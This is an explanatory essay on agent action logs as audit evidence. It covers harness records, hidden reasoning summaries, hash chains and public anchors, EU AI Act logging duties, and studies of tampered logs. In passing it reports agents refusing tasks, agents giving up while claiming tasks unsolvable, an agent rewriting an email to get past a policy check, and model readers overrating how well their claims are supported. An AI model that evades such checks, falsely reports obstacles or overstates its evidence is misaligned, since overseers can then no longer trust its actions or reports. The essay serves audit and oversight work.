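# Agent Action Logs as Evidence of What Language Models Do

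## What does an agent's log contain, and who writes it?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools to do things like search a database, edit a file or send a payment. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model its prompts, carries out the actions specified in its output and saves a record of what happened. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the last message. In loose usage, an agent's log is whatever the harness saved about a run.

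People use these logs in three main ways. Evaluators read them to find out how a model behaved on a test and why it passed or failed. After something goes wrong, incident investigators use them to reconstruct what the agent did. Firms keep them as legal records so they can show a regulator or a court what their system did. In each case, the reader did not see the events and has to rely on the log, so it matters what the log contains and who wrote it.

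### The agent loop

A run begins when the harness assembles a prompt, which usually contains the user's request, some standing instructions from the agent's operator, and a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on the servers of another company, the provider. The model returns ordinary text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request, written as text, to run a named tool with given arguments. It has no effect until the harness acts on it.

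The harness then runs the tool, or forwards the request to an outside system that does, and waits for the result. It saves an entry, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call or the run hits a limit on time, messages or cost.

Many current models also produce text before they act or answer, called stated reasoning or chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the Claude models, and OpenAI's guide, this reasoning can come between tool calls as well as at the start, so a long run may contain dozens of reasoning passages.

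### Refunding order 17

Suppose a shop gives an agent two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. An employee asks the agent to refund order 17, and the harness saves six entries.

| Entry | Content | Who wrote the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt: a request to refund order 17, plus the shop's 30-day rule and the list of tools | User (the request); harness (the rule and the tool list, as the shop configured them) |
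| 2 | Tool call: look up order 17 | Model |
| 3 | Result: one lamp, €40, delivered 9 days ago | Outside system (order database) |
| 4 | Stated reasoning: delivery was 9 days ago, inside the 30-day limit, so a refund is due. Tool call: refund €40 on order 17 | Model |
| 5 | Result: refund accepted, reference R-82; the call took 0.8 seconds | Outside system (the reply); harness (the timing) |
| 6 | Final report: order 17 was within the refund period and €40 is on its way to the customer | Model |

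The action log consists of the two tool calls, with their arguments and results, which are entries 2, 3 and 5 and the second half of entry 4. The transcript is all six entries. Entry 6 is the final report, the message in which the agent tells the user what it did. It is often the only part the user reads.

The right-hand column concerns the content of each entry, but the harness wrote the whole file, copying in the database's reply just as it copied the model's words. If the harness has a bug, or somebody has altered it, entry 5 can read "accepted" although the payment service returned an error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, maintains Inspect, a widely available evaluation harness. *Log Files*, AISI's guide to Inspect's records, says in a warning about opening files from strangers, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

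### Done, stated, caused

A reader might want this record to support any of three claims: that the agent refunded the money, that the model stated that the order was within the refund period, or that the model issued the refund *because* the order was within the refund period. Each claim needs different evidence.

Entry 4 shows only that the model requested a refund. Entry 5 is fairly good evidence that the payment service accepted the request, because it includes a reference number that someone can look up in the payment service's own records. The bank would have to confirm whether the €40 reached the customer. Entry 6 adds no evidence about the refund, because the model could have written the same sentence after an error message.

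Entries 4 and 6 are direct evidence of what the model stated, because the question is about the words themselves. The reader has to trust that the harness copied those words correctly and that the provider passed on the model's own words, which providers often don't do for stated reasoning.

No entry establishes why the model issued the refund. Entry 3 shows that the model had the delivery date before it issued the refund, so the date could have played a part. Entry 4 contains the model's stated reason. But the employee had asked for a refund in entry 1, and a model that just does what employees ask would have made the same two calls and could well have written the same reasoning. To separate the two explanations, someone has to rerun the agent with the delivery date changed to, say, 45 days ago, preferably many times, because agents do not behave identically on every run. If the agent still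 issues refunds, the 30-day rule did not determine its decision.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, uses more formal terms for these distinctions. It treats a run as a set of linked items and sorts the links by how each one came to exist. The harness emits an *instrumented* link as the event happens, for example to record that a call produced a particular result. A person or a model adds an *inferred* link afterwards, based on their judgment. A *declared* link is the agent's own report, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind.

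Under this scheme, a causal link between a piece of information and an action is always inferred, because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Establishing one requires replaying the run, removing an input, deliberately injecting a fault, or tracking how information flows through the run. A harness can log a trigger directly only when its own code starts a step whenever a certain event occurs, because the event then causes the step by construction. A reason taken from stated reasoning counts as declared, because the model emitted that text and it is "not an observation of the computation that produced the output". Wang and colleagues also do not count order in time as a link. Entry 4 can follow entry 3 without depending on it, although most people would read the table above as showing that it does.

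This division seems right, and it makes a log hard to grade as reliable or unreliable overall, because the same log can be good evidence of what the agent did but nearly worthless as evidence of why.

### What harnesses save

Harnesses differ a good deal in what they keep, and Wang and colleagues list a unified format among the field's open problems. Even one product's records can change format over time. The vendor Ellipsis warns in *Session events*, its documentation for agent sessions, that optional fields vary by harness version.

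A harness that saves only tool calls would keep the action log for order 17 and drop the prompt, the reasoning and the final report. An auditor could still check the refund against the payment service, but couldn't establish what the employee had asked for or what the agent told them afterwards.

The messages matter in evaluation too. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts from agents that attempted 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, security exercises in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string. According to the fuller write-up, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the agents ran in Inspect and used nine models, which two developers released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each task ten times. The models are old now, but the lesson about records does not depend on their skill.

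A pass rate does not distinguish between the reasons an agent fails. AISI found from the transcripts that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts and that another had triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents tended to give up on hard tasks, saying in about 30% of their messages that the task could not be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call every turn. Refusing and giving up would look much the same in an action log without messages, because in both cases the calls would stop.

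Inspect saves transcripts by default, and it is a useful example because AISI documents every field in its log format. According to AISI's technical reference, *inspect_ai.log*, the file records the model and its settings, the task, the software package versions, the revision of the evaluation code, and whether that code had uncommitted changes. For each attempt at a task, it also records the conversation, the final output, the scores and a list of timed events.

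AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the kinds of event. A model event contains the full input to the model, the available tools, the settings and the output, and it records whether the output came from a cache or a fresh call. A tool event contains the function's name, its arguments, the result, any error and the time of completion. In Inspect's format, the request in entry 4 and the execution in entry 5 are therefore separate events, so a reader can tell whether the harness acted on the request.

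Inspect also has an approval event, for set-ups in which a person or a program reviews each call before the harness executes it. The reviewer can approve, modify, reject or escalate the call, or terminate the run, and the event can hold both the original call and the modified one. If a supervisor cut the refund on order 17 from €40 to €20, an Inspect log would hold both amounts. Someone who had only a record of the model's output would wrongly believe that €40 was refunded.

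Even this format has gaps. Inspect cuts off input and output at 100 lines when it records events from the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands. AISI explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. For other calls, the file holds Inspect's own rendering of the exchange. With most of the large providers, Inspect also keeps the provider's ID for each request, except those sent in batches, so an investigator can ask the provider about a specific request. Users can turn on full raw logging, and they can also turn off the detailed record of each attempt.

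Users can also change the file afterwards. Inspect has functions for correcting a score or a tag that record a history of the edits, with the editor's name and any reason given. But AISI also shows users how to load a log, edit its contents directly and save it, and those changes may not leave any such history.

### Where the reasoning text comes from

A harness can save only the reasoning that the provider returns. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the provider can return all of it. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide for people who serve its open-weight models, sets a convention of returning the raw text unless the request excludes it.

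OpenAI keeps the reasoning text of its hosted models and returns opaque or encrypted items instead. A harness can send these items back on the next turn so that the model can continue from them, and a user can ask for a summary. Anthropic also never returns the raw text, but a user can get a summary written by a different model. On current Claude models the summary is off by default, and the harness receives an empty text field with a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that Anthropic's servers can decrypt. In a blog post, *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session files that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his disk. He found a 600-character signature and no text.

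Tool calls and final reports do not have this problem, because the harness receives them as the model's own output. But the reasoning in entry 4, the sentence about nine days and the 30-day limit, might be a second model's paraphrase. If so, the table needs to list the summarising model as another author, and the entry would show how that model described the agent's reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this, because no setting returns the original reasoning, and on several current models a request for it in the ordinary response may be refused.

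An empty reasoning field is ambiguous too. The model may have skipped reasoning on an easy request, or the provider may have withheld the text. Anthropic distinguishes these cases by omitting the reasoning block when the model skips reasoning and returning an empty block when the text is withheld. A bug can also leave the field empty. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a bug that returned empty summaries from GPT-5.2 and two GPT-5.4 models.

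Token counts can show whether an empty reasoning field means that the text is missing or that the model didn't reason. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. OpenAI reports how many tokens a model used for reasoning even though it hides the reasoning itself, and Inspect saves these counts when providers supply them. If the field is empty but the count is several thousand, the model reasoned and the text is missing. If the count is zero, there was no reasoning to save. According to AISI's *Reasoning*, the GPT-5.6 models sometimes skip reasoning on prompts they treat as easy, even at high effort settings.

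Inspect files all of this material under one type of content block. It finds the text by heuristics, such as looking for a field with a certain name or for markers around a passage of thinking. The block can therefore hold raw reasoning from one model and a summary from another. AISI notes that with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest setting, the block holds short progress notes written between tool calls. Meridian Labs (2026) publishes Scout, a program for analysing Inspect transcripts. Only in April 2026 did it start to distinguish thinking, summarised thinking and redacted thinking in the text that Scout's automated scanners read. Researchers using earlier versions may have mistaken a summary for the agent's own words.

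## What makes a log usable as an audit record?

An audit record lets someone who was not present establish what happened. Developers usually save logs for debugging, where they know the set-up, trust the file, and can run the agent again if something is missing. An auditor may arrive six months later, unable to repeat the events and with some reason to suspect the people who kept the file. An audit record therefore needs properties that a debugging log can lack.

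### Eight properties and how to test them

Suppose an auditor receives the shop's file on order 17, the €40 lamp refund. The table lists eight properties the file should have, with a test for each.

| Property | A test the auditor could apply |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Get the payment service's own list of refunds and look for each one in the log. Then have the agent attempt a forbidden refund and check that the log contains the refused attempt. |
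| Accuracy | Look up reference R-82 at the payment service and compare the order, amount and result with entry 5. |
| Attribution | From the record alone, name the employee who asked for the refund and the credential the harness used. |
| Order and time | Check that the lookup came before the refund, and compare the times with the payment service's clock. |
| Integrity | Change one character in a copy of the file and see whether the verification program reports it. |
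| Context | Rebuild the exact request to the model, with its version, system prompt, tool definitions and sampling settings. |
| Outcome | For every call, find a result, an error or a refusal. |
| Retention and access | Ask for a file from six months ago and for a list of everyone who has opened it. |

The sampling settings control how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. They matter if someone wants to run the agent again.

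Harnesses can easily miss denied attempts, because a blocked call often leaves no external trace. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the rule. A missing approval entry could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit entries for the start and end of each phase, but leave this as an open problem.

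Logging denied attempts need not slow an agent down much. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a log entry in every case. Nian and colleagues, some of whom built Aegis, report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, whereas a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

A log can also list every action but leave out so much detail that it is nearly useless. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. Suppose the auditor needs four fields for each of the two calls on order 17: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the caller. If the harness saves only the tools' names, coverage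 is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

A log has to record more than a credential to show who was responsible for an action. The harness probably issues every refund with the same payment key, which identifies the shop but not the employee. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that an auditor also has to know whose authority the agent used, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. Otherwise, an employee with no right to approve refunds could get one through an agent that has that right, and the log would show a valid credential. Even Aegis's entries identify only the direct caller, not the full chain of people and agents behind the call.

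### How two published lists compare

Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions of auditability from what an auditor has to determine: which action took place (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it complied with a rule (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution), and what protects the evidence (evidence integrity).

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call for audit trails with comprehensive coverage, chronological integrity, immutability and accessibility for audit. They also want "decisions as first class objects", meaning that approvals and waivers get their own entries, with reasons, alongside the technical events.

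Both lists overlap a good deal with the eight properties, but they differ in what they cover. The trail in Ojewale and colleagues' paper covers a model's training, release and deployment. An auditor could learn from it who approved the refund agent's model and which prompt template was live that week. As Nian and colleagues point out, the trail has no event types for tool calls, retries or handoffs between agents. Their own framework covers those but has no dimension for model version or sampling settings. They use "execution context" to mean things like approval state, the chain of callers and the phase of the run. An auditor of the refund agent would need both kinds of record.

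Policy checkability follows from the eight properties, so it is not listed as one of them. Nian and colleagues prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, then nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, no matter how many events the log contains. The shop's 30-day rule, for example, requires the delivery date. If the harness had saved entry 3 as "lookup succeeded", an auditor could not tell whether the refund complied. The result covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields, which excludes a rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer.

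Neither list includes accuracy, which seems to me the more serious omission. Record fidelity measures whether a field is present, not whether its content is true, and evidence integrity concerns changes made after the harness wrote the entry. A log with a false "accepted" in entry 5 could get the top score on all five dimensions in Nian and colleagues' list.

### A hash chain for order 17

Most proposals for protecting logs use a hash chain. A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it:

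h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. For order 17, h_1 depends on the prompt, h_2 on the prompt and the lookup, and h_6 on all six entries. The harness stores each hash next to its entry. To check the file, the auditor recomputes the hashes from the start and compares them with the stored ones.

If a manager later changes the refund in entry 4 from €40 to €20, the recomputed h_4 will differ from the stored one. If the manager also replaces h_4, the mismatch moves to h_5, because the harness computed the stored h_5 from the old h_4. Deleting entry 3, inserting a new entry or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

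But anyone can compute H. A manager with write access to the whole file could recompute h_4, h_5 and h_6 and produce a valid chain that shows a €20 refund. Only someone with a copy of the original h_6 would notice. So the chain means that one hash needs protecting instead of six entries.

Removing the end of the log is even easier. If the manager deletes entries 5 and 6, the hashes from h_1 to h_4 still match, and the file looks like the log of a run that stopped just after the model requested the refund. Recomputing the chain therefore can't rule out truncation unless something outside the file establishes how long the chain was, although Ojewale and colleagues claim that it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail.

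A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, because false entries can be hashed too. Nian and colleagues make a related point about sealing a log late. If the shop signs January's log in March, the signature is no evidence of what happened to the file in between.

They rank protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, a hash chain, and digital signatures. Signatures rank highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking is too generous if the organization that keeps the log also holds the signing key, because it could rewrite the log and sign it again. Who holds the key matters at least as much as whether there is a signature. Few researchers seem to reach this question, since Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed.

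### Anchors and the Agent Flight Recorder

Storing the latest hash somewhere the shop cannot change it protects against both rewriting and truncation. The harness could send h_6 to a timestamping authority, a service that signs the hash together with the current time. The shop could not then produce a shorter or altered file that matches h_6. The authority receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the refund.

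The timestamp shows only that the six entries existed by a certain time. It does not establish when the refund happened or cover entries written later. The shop could also hide the timestamp along with the missing entries, so the auditor has to receive the hashes directly or find them in a public place.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that publishes its hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields:

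- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their verdicts
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the information sources the agent had used
- the versions of the code involved
- any delegation from another agent

These logs deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. Reasoning text varies between providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

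The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, typically of 100. Within a batch it hashes the events' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. With it, someone can prove that an event belongs to a batch by supplying about seven hashes instead of the other 99 events. The recorder then combines the root M_t of batch t with the value for the batch before:

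R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))

The blockchain receives only R_t, which is 32 bytes long, and a pointer to the previous value. This public copy is the *anchor*.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of each layer on artificial logs of 10,000 events. They also tampered with the logs at ten positions to see what each layer would detect. The last column covers forks, in which the operator shows somebody else a second version of the history.

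| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With public anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event over a plain log. The paper describes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as what the system adds, but these are totals. Signing an anchor takes around 30 milliseconds once per batch, and in real use this could happen in the background. None of this would be noticeable next to a model call.

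With only a hash chain, edits and deletions went undetected only at the last event, because no later event contained its hash. In the test, the Merkle trees detected these changes too, but only because the hashes saved for each batch were still available for comparison. The authors acknowledge that if an intruder cuts off the end of the log, detection depends on a copy on another machine. Detecting forks requires the public anchor because each version of the history is consistent on its own.

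Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates apply assumed prices to computation measured on a test network. If the agent produces one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events unanchored. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

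These results are good evidence that sealing a log adds little overhead, but weaker evidence that anyone needs a blockchain. They come mostly from an artificial workload, with only 38 events from real coding agents as a check, and the paper does not test the system against a timestamping authority or signed summaries. It acknowledges that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping authority may be the better choice when both sides trust the same one. A public anchor is most useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a third party. Ordinary timestamps would probably be enough for the shop's refunds.

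No layer of the system helps if an action bypasses the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the record is complete. To look for missing actions, an auditor needs an independent ledger, a second account of the run written by a process the harness cannot alter.

### Replaying a log and rerunning the agent

An auditor with a well-sealed log may still want to see the run happen. Replaying the log and running the model again test different things.

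To replay the log, someone feeds the saved model outputs and tool results back into the harness's code, without running the model. Stand-ins have to replace the real tools, or the replay would send the customer another €40. A replay of order 17 would show whether the harness, given the model's output in entry 4, sends a request for €40 to the payment service. It could reveal a bug that changed the amount between the output and the request. It provides no new evidence about the model, because all the model's outputs come from the log.

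To rerun the agent, someone sends the original prompt to the model and has it generate new output. This does test the model, but it depends heavily on the context in the record. Ojewale and colleagues ask for enough of the live configuration to reconstruct the deployed system, including prompts, sampling settings, tools and safety filters. Even then, a second run may go differently, so whether the agent issues the refund again does not establish whether the log is true. If the provider has withdrawn that version of the model, only replay is possible.

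The word "replay" has another meaning in this literature. When Ojewale and colleagues describe replaying the hash chain, they mean recomputing the hashes, which involves neither the harness nor the model.

### What the law requires, and when

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be technically capable of automatically recording events over their lifetime. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. A high-risk system's logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring by the organisation that uses it.

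Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

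These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

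The three articles require much less than the eight properties. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could keep its logs in an ordinary editable database for six months and still comply with these articles.

### Standards for agent logs

Technical standards could fill in the details, but the work is at an early stage. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal is not yet a standard. Its second version, dated 19 August 2026, is an Internet-Draft under its author's name rather than that of an IETF working group. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews it, and according to its front page it should be cited only as work in progress.

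The draft's most useful idea is to require a record before certain actions. A log written afterwards can contain the words "policy check passed" even if no check took place until after the action. In high-risk systems, Sharif would require one entry with the authorisation decision before any payment or other change to the outside world, and another with the result afterwards. If the harness crashed halfway through order 17, the first entry would survive and the auditor would know that a refund might have gone out. However, the recorder itself supplies the label that marks an entry as written beforehand. Proving that the entry came first would take an outside timestamp earlier than the payment service's record of the refund.

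Sharif also distinguishes agents that write their own records from set-ups where an independent component writes the records and signs them with its own key. He recommends the second arrangement for deployments with stronger identity checks. This distinction addresses who holds the key, which Nian and colleagues' four levels leave out.

However, the draft is a poor guide to the law. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the Act's logging duties. It also places the six-month retention rule in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26(6), and presents the minimum log contents for biometric systems as if they applied to all high-risk systems.

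Two formal standards projects are closer to the Act. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which Sharif's draft mistakenly describes as a standard on life-cycle processes. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standard could matter more to companies, because if the EU formally recognises a standard under the Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

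OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to fields such as the requested model, the tool and the token counts, so that one program can read another's logs. The 2025 versions were still in development and omitted prompts and outputs by default. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that tools of this kind rely on the operator to cooperate. They can improve a log's context and coverage, but they do not protect it from tampering.

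### Privacy against completeness

The main objection to full logging is that it also creates a detailed file on people. The shop's log would contain what customers bought, where they live, and everything each employee asked the agent to do. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers or users. They recommend storing metadata rather than raw text, redacting logs, and recording who has looked at them. EU data protection law adds a practical difficulty, because it gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, while hash chains are designed to reveal any erasure.

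Sharif's format keeps personal content out of the audit record by storing hashes of the inputs, outputs and tool arguments. Any raw data has to stay in a separate system with its own access controls. Someone could still recover hashed content by hashing guesses until one matches, although Sharif's draft claims that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content. There are few enough plausible combinations of order number and refund amount to try them all. An auditor who receives only hashes also can't replay the run or check the 30-day rule.

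To erase an entry, Sharif would replace it with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, its time and the original hash. Readers can see that something is missing, and the rest of the chain still links up. But verification programs have to accept an entry whose contents do not match the chain. A manager who wanted to hide a bad refund could write the same tombstone and give privacy as the reason.

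Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event under its own key and leave only hashes and metadata in the sealed log. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys. This approach is better because it preserves the evidence and limits disclosure. However, if a court compels the operator to hand over a batch's key, every event in the batch becomes readable, and the operator has to destroy or replace that key to erase a single event. If the operator loses the encrypted contents, the anchors still prove that a log existed, but nobody can read it.

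Nian and colleagues reply that privacy is a constraint on how to design the evidence, not a reason to give up on it. They concede that they have not shown which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Their result about missing fields suggests choosing which fields to keep by the questions an audit must answer, since every field that the shop removes makes some questions unanswerable. Checking the 30-day rule requires an order number, a delivery date and a refund date, so the shop can remove the customer's name and address. This works for rules that the shop knows about in advance, but less well after an incident, when investigators often need a field that nobody expected to matter.

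## Can an outsider tell whether a log is complete and true?

An auditor can check a seal to see whether a file has changed. It is harder to tell whether the file was complete and true when the harness wrote it, because the auditor may have nothing else to compare it with. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three possible safeguards: a seal that the harness computes, a careful reader, and a second account of the run that the harness did not write. Only the second account worked well.

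### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three keep a log that the program itself writes and only adds to, and one of those also computes a checksum over its log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

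In the audit, Claude Sonnet 5 scored each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the audit and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, giving partial credit on the other. People who reviewed that disagreement without knowing which model gave which verdict sided with Claude. Two people rechecked 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, one short of the standard the researchers had set in advance, so the researchers dropped their claims about those properties. The audit leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen frameworks are nearly dormant. It is fairly good evidence about open-source coding agents but provides little evidence about commercial products.

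The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected.

Harnesses also lose content even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or includes an unsupported argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, without saving the rejected reply or the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the released version with GPT-5.5, and 19 of the 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had an unsupported argument, and two remain unexplained.

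An auditor who only wants to know what changed on the computer loses little here, because SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused. But the log gives an incomplete account of what the model *tried* to do, with no sign that anything is missing. The researchers' checks found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5, so anyone who used these logs to compare the three models' behavior would be relying on records with different amounts missing.

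The checks found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. The true total is slightly higher, because the checks flagged only 15 of the 19 GPT-5.5 records with missing calls.

### A benchmark for readers of logs

To measure how much a reader can learn from a record, Dai and colleagues had agents fix software faults. Eight of the fourteen tasks recreate failures from real production systems, using small code repositories and synthetic data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of bugs from open-source projects.

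Five harnesses attempted the tasks. Three are products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two come from research (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Each harness attempted each task twice, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs. GPT-5.5 drove 84 runs on aider and the two research harnesses.

The readers were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a group of human volunteers. A model reader received the record of one run and two items the researchers had produced themselves: the failing test's output before the run and the code changes by the end. It had to identify the agent's steps, the fault the agent addressed, whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the record. Three other model set-ups graded the answers about the fault against a key, and an answer counted as correct if two of them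 agreed. Volunteers repeated several of these measurements on samples.

### Right answers, overrated evidence

On the runs that Claude drove, Claude named the fault in 91% of cases, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17%.

That comparison exaggerates how much the record contributed, because readers with the record also had the two extra items. Claude named the fault in 64% of runs with those items alone, and DeepSeek did in 39%, so the record still helped a good deal. The scores depend on the grader, and the strictest one put Claude at 72% instead of 91%. Five volunteers who read one record per task named the fault in 11 of 14 tasks by majority vote, although only 41 of their 70 individual answers were correct.

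Readers were worse at reconstructing what the agent did. The typical answer covered only 33% to 40% of the distinct actions that the agent took on the task's files, though most of the steps that readers listed had happened.

Readers also had to quote the passages that supported their answers. A program located each quotation and labelled it by author. Suppose a reader of the log for order 17 claims that the shop refunded €40. A quotation from the final report would be only the agent's words, while "refund accepted" in entry 5 would be tool output that the harness recorded. A list of refunds obtained directly from the payment service would come from outside the harness.

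The program counted a quotation as corroborated if it matched any text other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient, because the harness could have falsified the tool output. The three readers also labelled their own quotations, and all of them overrated them.

| Reader | Corroborated, according to the program | Corroborated, according to the reader | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
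| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69% | 87% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 94% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41% | 96% | 55 |

Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap would be at least 10 points. It was 30, and DeepSeek's was 47.

The gap could partly reflect disagreement about what counts as corroborated. Volunteers who labelled 100 of the quotations agreed with the program on 82. Of the rest, they couldn't find ten, graded seven lower than the program did, and graded one higher, so human labels would probably widen the gap. Two models agreed with the program less often, on 72 and 68 quotations, but their grades were sometimes higher than the program's and sometimes lower. The 18-point gap is therefore less certain than the other two, which are too large for such disagreement to explain.

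An auditor can reasonably use a model to find out what probably went wrong in a run, but should put little trust in model-generated assurances that independent evidence supports the answer.

### Why an 85% detection rate can be poor

To test whether readers notice altered records, the researchers copied 115 records and changed one thing in each copy. They removed a message or tool result (an *omission*), changed one (a *rewrite*), or added one that never existed (a *fabrication*). A typical rewrite turned a failing test into a passing one. They improved the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which is close to chance. DeepSeek picked it 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. The test therefore measures whether readers notice careful changes, and clumsy ones would be easier to find.

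| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

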